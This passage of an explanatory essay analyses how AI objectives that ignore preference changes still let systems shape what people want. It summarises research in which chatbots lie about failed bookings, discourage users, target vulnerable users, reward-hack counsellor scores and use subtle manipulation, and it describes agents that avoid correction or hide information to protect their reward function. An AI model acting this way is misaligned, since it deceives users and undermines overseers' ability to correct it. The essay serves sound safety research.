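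Everitt and colleagues suggest a manual override. If the counterfactual reward function causes trouble, the user can replace the process that computes it with one that always returns the current reward function. They would design the agent to plan as if the process will never change, so that it has no reason to resist the replacement. The patient could then insist on walks. But if the system had already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he could use the same override to demand more conspiracy content. The override is safer if someone the agent has not influenced controls it.

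How much it matters to ignore real changes in preferences depends on what the system is for. A news program can probably ignore the tastes it creates and still be useful. But Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or therapy chatbot, and some proposed objectives try to permit it. They describe a chatbot trained on the current preferences of Charlie, a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them. A simulated baseline would reflect Charlie's change of mind if he came to it by himself, but not if the therapy caused it.

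## Influence through channels the objective leaves open

An agent trained on counterfactual preferences can still change what people want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes between removing an incentive to influence people, for example by restricting what a system can affect, and hiding it. A designer hides the incentive by having the system plan with an inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs have no effect on some part of the user's state. Path-specific objectives hide the incentive in this sense, so the system's outputs can still affect that part of the user's state.

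An agent trained on counterfactual preferences can still influence people in three ways. It may change their preferences as a side effect of something else that earns it reward. It may give up one way of influencing them and switch to another that the objective still counts. Or the designers may have left a channel out of their causal graph, so they never cut it.

### A recommender that changes tastes without gaining from it

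Farquhar and colleagues measured side effects in their recommender simulation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws ten users, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network picks an article for each. Users click with a probability that depends on their current interest in that type of article, and each click earns the network one point. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever the network showed them. Every ten steps, the best networks replace the worst, which favours networks whose users have become more predictable.

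The team ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. They compared ordinary scoring with the three path-specific versions: frozen preferences, assumed drift and a simulated policy of random recommendations. They measured how far tastes had moved by the cosine distance between a user's original and current preferences, which is zero if the user's relative interests have not changed.

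All three versions produced less preference drift than ordinary scoring. Loyalty changed as much as before, which the team intended, since they had not treated it as delicate. Preferences still drifted under every version, and they drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random and learned nothing.

A recommender that guesses people's favourites well shows them the same topics repeatedly, so their tastes shift faster as its guesses improve. The team also tested the older method of moving recommenders between groups of users. Drift was small at first, while the method slowed learning, but increased later when the method made the recommenders more accurate. Some of the drift therefore comes from giving users what they like, and changing the recommender's incentives will not remove it.

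The simulation assumes that users come to like whatever they see, so the experiment cannot show how fast real tastes would drift. It does show that removing the incentive is not enough to keep preferences where they were.

### Why stability is hard to prove

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues claim safety only for delicate states that are also stable, so that accidents are unlikely to harm them. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

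They also borrow a distinction from computer security between preventing accidents and preventing attacks. Some websites make users type a project's name before deleting it, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. A secret password would prevent both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that resist accidents but not attacks, because these objectives turn an agent that might attack into one that can only cause accidents.

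One example of ordinary behaviour that does harm shows that a system is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. If someone can harm a state deliberately, some sequence of actions harms it, and an agent might take the same actions without intending harm. No delicate state is therefore stable under every possible behaviour. Designers can at most argue that their agent is unlikely to take the harmful actions, given what it is trying to do. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as empirical and a matter of degree.

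The answer can also depend on the agent. In the simulation, tastes were more stable under random recommendations than under accurate ones, so a test with a weak recommender would have underestimated how much a strong one changes tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for parts of the world that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for parts that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues offers some support for the political case, since its stealth chatbot barely moved people's views. But unintended influence can still be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. A recommender that optimises only for this user's interest would still radicalise them.

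In the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, a recommender will change opinions whichever posts it recommends.

### When serving a preference means changing it

Sometimes an agent cannot satisfy people's preferences without changing them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, a reluctant poet. His initial preferences require the assistant to make him a poet, and becoming one changes those preferences.

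The assistant would score just as well if Derek loved his new life, so by the definition of a control incentive, his change of heart is a side effect. But it is certain to happen, because the outcome Derek ranks highest comes with different preferences. Carroll and colleagues add that his dissatisfaction could be arbitrarily large without affecting the assistant's score. The problem remains even if designers treat one set of preferences as correct and always use it, since satisfying those preferences may still cause the person to lose them.

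Hiding the effect on preferences can even remove a useful deterrent. Carroll and colleagues describe a site whose clickbait attracts readers at first but makes them stop trusting its recommendations. They list this example among the cases where natural-shifts reward still leads to undesirable influence.

In a hypothetical example, a site must choose one style of headline for ten days. Readers who trust the site click on 60 headlines a day if the style is sober and 80 if it is clickbait. After one day of clickbait, the same readers click on only 30 a day, whatever the style.

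| Style | Actual clicks over ten days | Clicks with trust held at its original level |
|---|---|---|
| Sober headlines | 10 × 60 = 600 | 600 |
| Clickbait | 80 + 9 × 30 = 350 | 10 × 80 = 800 |

A program scored on ten days of actual clicks chooses sober headlines because losing readers' trust would reduce later clicks, while a program that must ignore its effect on trust chooses clickbait. The designers could prevent the clickbait by leaving trust out of the delicate state, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty, but the program would then have an incentive to build trust by any means, including dishonest ones.

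Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter objective that allows only policies under which people's preferences develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. This rules out side effects and would leave Derek alone, but in most of their examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

### When persuasion stops paying

An agent that can no longer gain from changing users' opinions will turn to its next-best option, which may not be serving them honestly. Suppose a social media program earns points when users donate to charitable causes. It can suggest causes a user already supports, persuade the user that a new cause matters, or fill the user's feed with posts from friends who have donated to the new cause. Many users who see those posts will donate to avoid looking stingy, whatever they think of the cause.

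| What the program does | Ordinary score | Score with opinions held at the baseline | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests causes the user already supports | 5 | 5 | Almost none |
| Persuades the user to care about a new cause | 10 | 3 | Changes them directly |
| Shows posts from friends who have donated to it | 8 | 8 | Changes them later |

Under ordinary scoring, the program persuades users. Once the designers fix users' opinions at the baseline for scoring, persuasion earns only 3 points, from the few users who would have donated to the new cause anyway. The friends' posts still earn 8 points because social pressure works on people whose opinions have not changed, so the program chooses the posts over honest service.

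Users' opinions still change, because people who have given money to a cause and see only friends who approve of it are likely to start believing in it. The program has a control incentive over social pressure, which the designers did not treat as delicate, but not over users' opinions, because those do not affect its score.

The objective does not include the last column of the table, so the switch could make matters worse. If persuasion moved opinions by 4 points on some scale and the friends' posts moved them by 6, holding opinions at the baseline would increase the change by half.

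The designers could also hold social pressure at a baseline. If that cut the score for the friends' posts to 2, the program would go back to honest service. Or they could improve the honest service until it earned more than 8 points. In general, an honest action is best only if it scores higher than every other option still does after such baselines are applied, including options that nobody thought of when writing the objective.

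A theorem about a different safety method shows the same pattern. *MONA* (2025) describes training an agent only on each action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the action, so that the agent does not learn long manipulative plans. The theorem uses the graphical test for control incentives. An ordinary agent can have a control incentive over every later state and reward, but a MONA agent has one only over the immediate result of its action and over the approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by changing the situation that the overseer is about to judge.

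### What language models do when one tactic stops working

Experiments with language models have produced this kind of switch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

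The team then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the donation example's terms, lying was the 10-point option, discouraging users from booking was the 8-point option, and admitting the error was the honest service that earned too little.

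The filter often reduced harmful behaviour in the other settings. The team tried several versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid, and none was clearly the best. Standard safety tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour that remained.

Influence can also concentrate on particular people. In a setting where users discussed personal problems such as drug use, the team had only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a change would barely count towards a limit on average influence.

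These results come from simulated users, and the team acknowledges that some of the users' reactions were unrealistic. None of the chatbots had a counterfactual preference objective, and the filter resembles one only in that it blocks one way of earning a good rating and leaves the others open.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated blocking. The researchers trained a language model to reply as a counsellor and scored its replies with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. The language model learned habits that raised its score without improving its replies. By the end of training, it began about 60% of replies with "Okay".

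The team collected these habits and made about 15,000 new training examples in which a good reply with none of them was preferred to a reply with at least one. They added these to the reward model's original 30,000 or so examples and trained the counsellor again. The predicted preferences kept rising, but the quality of its conversations, measured by a separate benchmark, first improved and then fell. The counsellor now exploited the reward model through mostly different habits.

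Their alternative is to keep adding penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent replies and can propose one new penalty. Each reply earns the reward model's score minus 0.5 points for every currently penalized habit it shows.

This worked much better. The final benchmark score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, though the most common ones persisted at low rates. So switching tactics does not always defeat a designer who keeps watching for new ones. But many of these habits were stylistic, and a second model could spot them by reading a few dozen replies. A gradual change in what users want would be much harder to detect that way.

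Evidence from models already in use is less direct. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 language models as advisers to a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, and an AI judge rated each conversation from 0 to 10 for each of 15 manipulative tactics. Flat denial of facts never appeared in the 13,000 conversations. Subtler tactics, such as obscuring the issue or reframing how the user saw it, averaged between 2 and 3. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training has suppressed the blatant tactics and left the subtle ones. That is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after safety training, so the blatant tactics may always have been rare.

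Telling the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for fostering dependence by 1.41 and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03, but its scores for obscuring and reframing rose. The simulated user still became better at resisting influence, so the switch was probably an improvement. Across all the models, emotional blackmail was strongly linked to weaker resistance (a correlation of −0.81), while obscuring the issue had almost no link (−0.08), so subtler tactics are not necessarily more harmful.

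Whether a model settles on a harmful tactic also depends on how much reward honest replies earn. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models in three settings adapted from work by Williams and colleagues. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful or flattering replies. In the setting about personal problems, larger models exploited these users less (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) and earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful. Larger models exploited these users more in a setting where users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time (+0.81) and in one about politics (+0.72). Larger models may be better both at finding honest ways to please people and at working out which users they can exploit.

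Designers cannot test one kind of manipulation and assume the result holds for the rest. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated others in each of six environments, from negotiations to office-style tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

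### Channels missing from the graph

In the donation example, the designers could at least have known about social pressure. If their graph had instead had a single arrow from posts to donations, the graphical test would correctly show no control incentive over opinions, and nothing in the graph would indicate that the friends' posts were exerting social pressure.

This can happen even when the graph contains no mistake. Holtman explains, in reply to Armstrong and Gorman, that an analyst can always replace a path through a variable with one arrow without changing the predictions. How many variables to show is a choice about the level of detail. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* also warns that the right variables and arrows for a given training setup are often ambiguous.

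In Armstrong and Gorman's game example, a program picks opponents for new players and profits when those players buy weapons. Their detailed graph lets an opponent affect spending in only two ways, by changing how the player ranks the weapons or what the player knows about the game. Holtman points out that an opponent might also win the fight and steal everything the player owns, so that the player has to buy replacements. If designers held both ranking and knowledge at their original values, the program would still have an incentive to match new players with thieves.

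Whether the program acts on that reason depends on how it makes predictions. If it calculates spending entirely from the designers' graph, it cannot predict the profit from theft, though it may still pick a thief by accident. If it uses records to learn which opponents lead to higher spending, it can find that thieves are profitable even though the graph lacks that arrow.

A channel missing from the designers' causal graph can also let an agent influence the target itself. Suppose a news site shows inert posts to a control group of readers and uses their measured preferences as the target for scoring the stories a program shows everyone else. The graph has no arrow from those stories to the control group, but the two groups of readers talk to each other. If the program turns its own readers into football fans, the share of the control group that wants football might rise from 20% to 30%,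 and football stories would then score 50% higher. Training on these scores could reward the program for influencing the control group through its own readers, even though the objective was supposed to prevent it from influencing the target. The site could reduce the problem by choosing a control group with few ties to its other readers, but those people might want different things.

Even a variable the designers have identified may cover only part of what they want to protect. Holtman describes an agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can change its reward function. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, meaning that replacing the future signal with any other would leave its expected score unchanged. It therefore gains nothing by tampering with the signal. But the terminal is also a physical object, and the agent may have an incentive to dismantle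 it for spare parts for the factory or scrap metal for more paperclips.

Holtman's solution is to make the terminal's parts not worth taking. The designers put the terminal far from the factory and keep a steady supply of spares and scrap close to the factory. They have to do this in the real world and rely on the agent to learn it correctly, because the agent builds its own model of where materials are. Similarly, a program that gains nothing from a user's opinions may still gain from the user's money, free time or contacts, and someone who spends every evening on a site is likely to come away with different opinions.

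## Recomputing the target over time

An agent that makes many decisions needs a target for each of them. Designers can set the baseline once, so that the counterfactual branches off when they first switch the agent on, or reset it before every decision, so that the counterfactual branches off from the actual situation at that point. If they set it only once, the target can end up far from what people now want. Resetting it makes the agent's past influence part of the target, and the agent's decisions can then contradict one another.

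### Ten small shifts

Suppose a reader wants half of a news page to be about politics, a preference of 0.50. Inert posts would not change this preference, but the program's stories raise it by 0.03 at each step as a side effect.

| After step | Actual preference | Target with baseline set once | Target with baseline reset at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
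| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

By the end, the reset baseline includes every shift, because each decision left out only the 0.03 it was about to cause and took the earlier shifts as given. With the baseline set once, the program still uses 0.50 as the reader's preference, so it fills half the page with politics for someone who now wants 80%.

Resetting also means that no calculation includes the total change. Someone who checks each decision against its own baseline will find ten changes of 0.03 but miss the total of 0.30. Designers can avoid this by keeping a record of the first measurement, even if they reset the agent's target.

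A baseline set once has a different problem because the simulation has to predict further ahead with each step. If the simulator errs by 0.01 per step, always in the same direction, the target is off by 0.10 after ten steps and 0.50 after fifty. A reset baseline starts from a fresh measurement, so its forecast for the next step is off by only 0.01.

The main proposals differ on this point: Farquhar and colleagues reset the baseline before each decision, while Everitt and colleagues set it once.

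### A last exposure that is never the last

Resetting can also turn a harmless plan into a harmful one. In the conspiracy example, when the system starts with Bob already a conspiracy theorist, the natural-shifts objective leads it to expose him once more and then leave him alone. That result assumes the system plans the whole run against one baseline. Carroll and colleagues also found that if it replans at every step from Bob's current views, it never stops exposing him.

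The agent scores the first step by Bob's conspiracy views and all later steps by his original views, because he would have returned to those without the system. The best ten-step plan is to expose him once and then do nothing, for 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 points. The agent takes the first step, but the exposure keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, so the next calculation gives the same plan. After ten steps the agent has exposed him ten times, for a total of 100 − 9 × 100 = −800 points by the first day's baseline.

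An agent is time-inconsistent if its later choices undo its earlier plans because its objective has changed. Changing plans only because of new information doesn't count, as when a driver turns back at a closed road but keeps the same destination.

People behave like this too. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of someone who would most like to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but who prefers to go home once they have bought it. The cause is how people discount later rewards rather than a moving baseline, but it also becomes unclear whether the best policy would send the person to exercise or let them go home. Bob's tenth exposure is similarly right by that day's target but wrong by the first day's.

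Resetting the baseline sometimes helps. Consider Derek, the reluctant poet. If his assistant freezes his preferences at the start, it keeps him writing poetry permanently. If it resets the baseline at each step, it stops encouraging him once he dislikes life as a poet, but it will start again if he goes back to dreaming of poetry.

### Two courses that nobody finishes

An agent can waste all its work if its target keeps changing. Suppose an assistant can prepare a Spanish course or a piano course for a user who would like them about equally. Preparing either course takes two steps. The assistant loses 1 point per step and gains 5 points for finishing a course, and it loses all progress if it switches courses. Before every step, it re-estimates which course the user would have wanted under the baseline policy, and the answer flips each time.

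| Step | Estimated target | What the assistant does | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spanish | Prepares half the Spanish course | −1 |
| 2 | Piano | Drops Spanish, prepares half the piano course | −2 |
| 3 | Spanish | Drops piano, starts Spanish again | −3 |
| 4 | Piano | Drops Spanish, starts piano again | −4 |

At every step, the plan to finish the current favourite is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points, so starting it beats doing nothing. After ten steps, the assistant has lost 10 points and finished neither course. It would have lost no points by doing nothing, and sticking with either course would have given the user something they wanted.

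This can happen even if the user's preferences stay the same. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose reward function takes the agent's internal beliefs as input. One prediction model might represent 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the world has changed. Retraining the model that simulates a reader could change a counterfactual target in a similar way.

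When the flips are only noise, the assistant can avoid the waste by acting on probabilities instead of its best guess. Suppose it has finished half the Spanish course and now puts the chance that piano is the right target at 51%. Finishing Spanish is worth 0.49 × 5 − 1 = 1.45 points, while switching is worth 0.51 × 5 − 2 = 0.55, so it finishes Spanish. This doesn't help if the objective itself changes from step to step, because then only the current target has any value.

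Some experimental evidence suggests that inconsistency generally hurts performance. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compared a time-consistent agent with a time-inconsistent one that received the same information, including the time step. The consistent agent earned more in 33 of 50 games. The advantage is modest, it rests on three training runs per game, and the inconsistency came from discounting, so the result is weak evidence of how much a moving preference target would hurt performance.

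### Foreseeing the change or ignoring it

An assistant that could foresee the flips would not start either course in the example above. But if it could prevent the next estimate by giving up 1 point, it could finish the first course with a net gain of 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 points. An agent that can foresee changes to its target therefore has a reason to protect the current one.

Everitt and colleagues analyse this in agents that use their current reward function to score the whole future, a design they trace to Schmidhuber. At step $k$, such an agent maximises

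$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function then in force. At the next step, it uses $\Theta_{k+1}$. This amounts to freezing the target and resetting it at each step.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then receive a correction and push them out again to make room for diamonds.

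To plan, the agent has to predict its own later actions, which it can do in two ways. A "TI-considering" (time-inconsistency-considering) agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is in force by then. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its later actions will keep serving the current one.

In the grid, the considering agent predicts that a correction from the user would make it collect diamonds, which its initial function does not reward. So it walks around the user, avoids the squares that change its function, and collects rocks. The ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds only because the user happens to stand on its route.

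Everitt and colleagues prove that a considering agent's only possible incentive concerning its reward function is to preserve it, and that an ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it at all. The proofs rest on the same assumptions as the result for counterfactual reward functions, though the ignoring agent needs only two of them:

| Assumption | Needed for the considering agent | Needed for the ignoring agent |
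|---|---|---|
| The reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world | Yes | Yes |
| The reward at each step depends on the state at that step, not on which reward function is then in force | Yes | Yes |
| The reward function reveals nothing about how the world works | Yes | No |

If the last assumption fails, a considering agent may tamper with its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. The ignoring agent doesn't have this reason to tamper, because it plans as if its future self will never look at later reward functions.

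People's preferences can break all of these assumptions. They affect what people do, and they also carry information. For example, a patient who suddenly asks for walks has probably heard something about their heart. Many people also care about what they will want in future; a religious person may dread losing their faith. An ignoring agent aimed at people's current preferences may therefore still gain from changing them.

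The medical case shows why this matters even when the assumptions roughly hold. Suppose the patient will learn the test result from a letter in four weeks and attends whatever the assistant books. Under the patient's current preferences, a week of marathon training is worth 10 points and a week of walks 2.

| Agent | Score it expects if the letter arrives | Score it expects if it hides the letter |
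|---|---|---|
| Considering | 4 × 10 + 8 × 2 = 56 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Ignoring | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

The considering agent gains 64 points by hiding the letter. The ignoring agent gains nothing by hiding it, so it lets the letter arrive and then switches to walks. But if a fixed 12-week training contract is slightly cheaper than weekly bookings, the ignoring agent signs it, and eight weeks of training are wasted.

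Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A considering agent might, for example, keep a fraudster from talking a saver into a bad investment, but it would use the same methods against an honest adviser. For an agent aimed at human preferences, blocking honest advice seems much worse than wasting work, at least where the work is easy to undo. Designers may not be able to choose freely, because the learning algorithm partly determines which kind of agent they get.

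Setting the baseline once avoids the choice, because the agent's earlier and later decisions then share a target. According to Everitt and colleagues, methods that use the current version of a variable have to deal with time-inconsistency, while methods that use a quantity outside the agent's influence are harder to specify and take more computation.

### The person in the river

In the ice-cream example, resetting the baseline lets an agent use a harm it has caused. Farquhar and colleagues call the push "barging" and give these payoffs:

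| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the run ends | 1 point, and the run ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the run ends |
| Push the person | The person falls in, 0 points | Nothing happens |

The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay at their current position, so it takes the short way only once the person is in the river, even if the agent pushed them in by accident.

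The team also judged the agents by a score that includes an 11-point penalty for a push, to represent the harm that the original reward leaves out.

| Agent | Average reward | Average after the penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, never errs | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, acts at random 10% of the time | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues defend the third agent because it responds to the world as it finds it and never pushes anyone on purpose, which in many cases is what designers want. They add that a less flexible agent that refused the short way even after an accident would do worse on the penalised score. The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the agent pushed the person in about 5% of runs. An agent that made the same errors but always took the long way would score only about 1 − 0.05 × 11 ≈ 0.5, because refusing the ice cream after an accident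 does not help the person in the river.

There are also reasons to call the behaviour a failure. The agent has no incentive to be careful. If walking past the person slowly reduced its reward by 0.1 points and rushing carried a 5% risk of knocking them in, the agent would rush, because its calculation assumes the person stays in place either way. It would also have no reason to pull them out afterwards. Anyone who compared the two path-specific agents by reward would prefer the clumsy one, which earned 1.43 points while the other earned 1.

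A baseline set once could keep the agent from benefiting from the accident. If the default is to take the long way, the person would still be on the path under that baseline, so the agent would keep treating the short way as blocked. It would then take the long way unnecessarily, and the person would still be wet.

Taking the short way seems defensible after a single rare accident. It is harder to defend when accidents happen at every step, as with the reader whose interest in politics rises by 0.03 each time. The program never plans those shifts, but it bases every later page on them.

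### The same choice in research on side effects

Researchers who try to stop agents from causing unnecessary damage face the same decision about baselines. They usually subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each difference between the actual world and a baseline world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this work is a reference point for measuring impact and not a standard for judging performance. In the notation of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

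$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

They compare three baselines, which correspond roughly to frozen preferences, a simulated baseline set once and a simulated baseline reset at each step:

- the starting state;
- the "inaction" baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything;
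- the "stepwise inaction" baseline, the state it would be in if the agent had done everything so far except its last action.

Each of the simpler baselines fails in a small simulated world. In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do without touching the sushi. When the baseline was the starting state, most versions of the penalty made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. The inaction baseline avoids this, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

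In another test environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Many versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting". It did not occur with penalties that applied only to irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. The stepwise baseline prevented offsetting under every penalty they tested.

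The reader's drifting preference shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose designers penalise a news program by the distance between the reader's preference and the baseline. A stepwise penalty charges 0.03 for each of the ten shifts, or 0.30 in total. A penalty with the baseline set once charges for the whole distance from 0.50 at every step, which adds up to

$$0.03 + 0.06 + \dots + 0.30 = 1.65,$$

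and it charges another 0.30 for every further step that the reader stays at 0.80. The program can stop these charges by pushing the reader back, even if the reader's new interest is welcome. The reset preference objective from the start of this section charges nothing for any of the shifts. A stepwise penalty is therefore a stricter safeguard than a reset target, although both branch off at the same moment.

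The stepwise baseline, however, misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so a simple comparison finds no damage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so the comparison still finds none. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing further, then comparing the two futures. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

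The repair is incomplete. In a 2020 forum post that Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, Krakovna describes a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once it is moving, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if the agent does nothing. The agent is penalised for this predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so running the light adds no further penalty, and braking may incur one. With an inaction baseline set only once, the agent has a reason to brake, because the collision is still compared with a world in which the car never moved.

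A commenter on the post concludes from this that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. Before the car accelerates, the penalty treats the pedestrian's death as the agent's doing, but one step later it treats the death as something that would happen anyway. The same could happen if a news program subscribed a reader to an extreme channel. The daily messages would then be the default, so cancelling them would count as a deviation.

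Krakovna argues that undoing an effect is good or bad depending on whether the effect was part of the task. For example, it is good to close the front door on the way to the shop but bad to smash the rescued vase. One solution is to set the baseline once and reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact, so that smashing it loses reward. Another is to reset the baseline only when the agent earns a reward, which works if rewards are rare and mark real progress.

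For preferences, the nearest equivalent would be to restart the baseline only after the person has approved the change so far. The patient could approve the switch to walks, and a program's unnoticed drift would not enter the target until somebody reviewed it. This fails for anyone who is already locked in. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would approve his own change.

Doing nothing can also be a poor default no matter when the baseline branches off. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no damage compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task.

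Designers choose the stepwise baseline despite these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it never penalises inaction and doesn't penalise the same action more than once.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the side effects of an agent's actions much as an insurer would. It compares each action with a default that depends on everything that has happened so far, but a contract fixes the rule for choosing that default in advance. The operator therefore can't look at the price first and then pick the default that minimizes it. The same precaution would suit a reset preference target, whose operator could otherwise choose a new baseline policy whenever the old one became inconvenient. Fixing the rule would not stop the drift from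 0.50 to 0.80, because each comparison would still start from wherever the reader has ended up.

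## What happens when learning systems are trained this way

The results so far mostly describe an agent that does whatever scores highest under its objective. Real systems get their behaviour from training, which adjusts a policy in many small steps and may stop when the policy is still far from optimal. The outcome also depends on the training algorithm, the simulator and how designers choose between finished versions. A system can therefore have a safe objective and still learn to change what people want.

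### How selection brings an incentive back

One way to stop a program from investing in changes to its readers is to make it short-sighted by rewarding each action only for its immediate result. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this can fail if a second training process runs on top of the first.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its own previous move:

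| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an extra 0.5 points immediately but lowers the next step's reward by 1 point, so a short-sighted agent should defect. The researchers wanted this behaviour because cooperating stands for a change that brings a reward only later, such as making readers more predictable.

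With ordinary short-sighted learning, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. The team then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many agents now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why. Five agents all cooperate, earning 0 points per step, until one starts to defect. It earns 0.5 points for its first defection, so the selection process copies it. But each defector earns −0.5 from its second defection onwards, and copies of the cooperators soon replace it. Each agent still learns only from immediate rewards, while selection favours agents whose earlier moves left them well placed.

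The same could happen to a counterfactual preference objective. Suppose a news site trains 20 versions of its program on the clicks readers would have given with their baseline preferences. Two versions tie for the highest score with 50 clicks, but one hardens readers' opinions as a side effect and gets 70 actual clicks. If the site keeps whichever version gets the most actual clicks, it will choose the one that hardens opinions. To prevent this, it would have to use the counterfactual score for selection too, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their recommender experiment.

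The incentive can also return without selection. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with no weight on future rewards and no selection between agents, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent kept cooperating most of the time. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so its records make cooperation look more rewarding than it is. The agent always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it a particular first memory and starting state.

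Their remedy is environment swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to whichever agent arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most tests, though cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten agents and selection at every step. In the Q-learning test, swapping eliminated persistent cooperation.

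Swapping did not work in the team's recommender simulation, which Farquhar and colleagues later reused. Selection made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Swapping barely affected this drift, and without selection it slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest that each copy's users change in their own way, so the best recommendations differ from copy to copy. Farquhar and colleagues add that agents eventually return to copies they have already influenced, so swapping only weakens the incentive.

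The simulation also suggests that tests on weak systems can be misleading. When the team compared recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased drift only above about 60% accuracy and reduced it at low accuracy.

### How the algorithm affects what an agent anticipates

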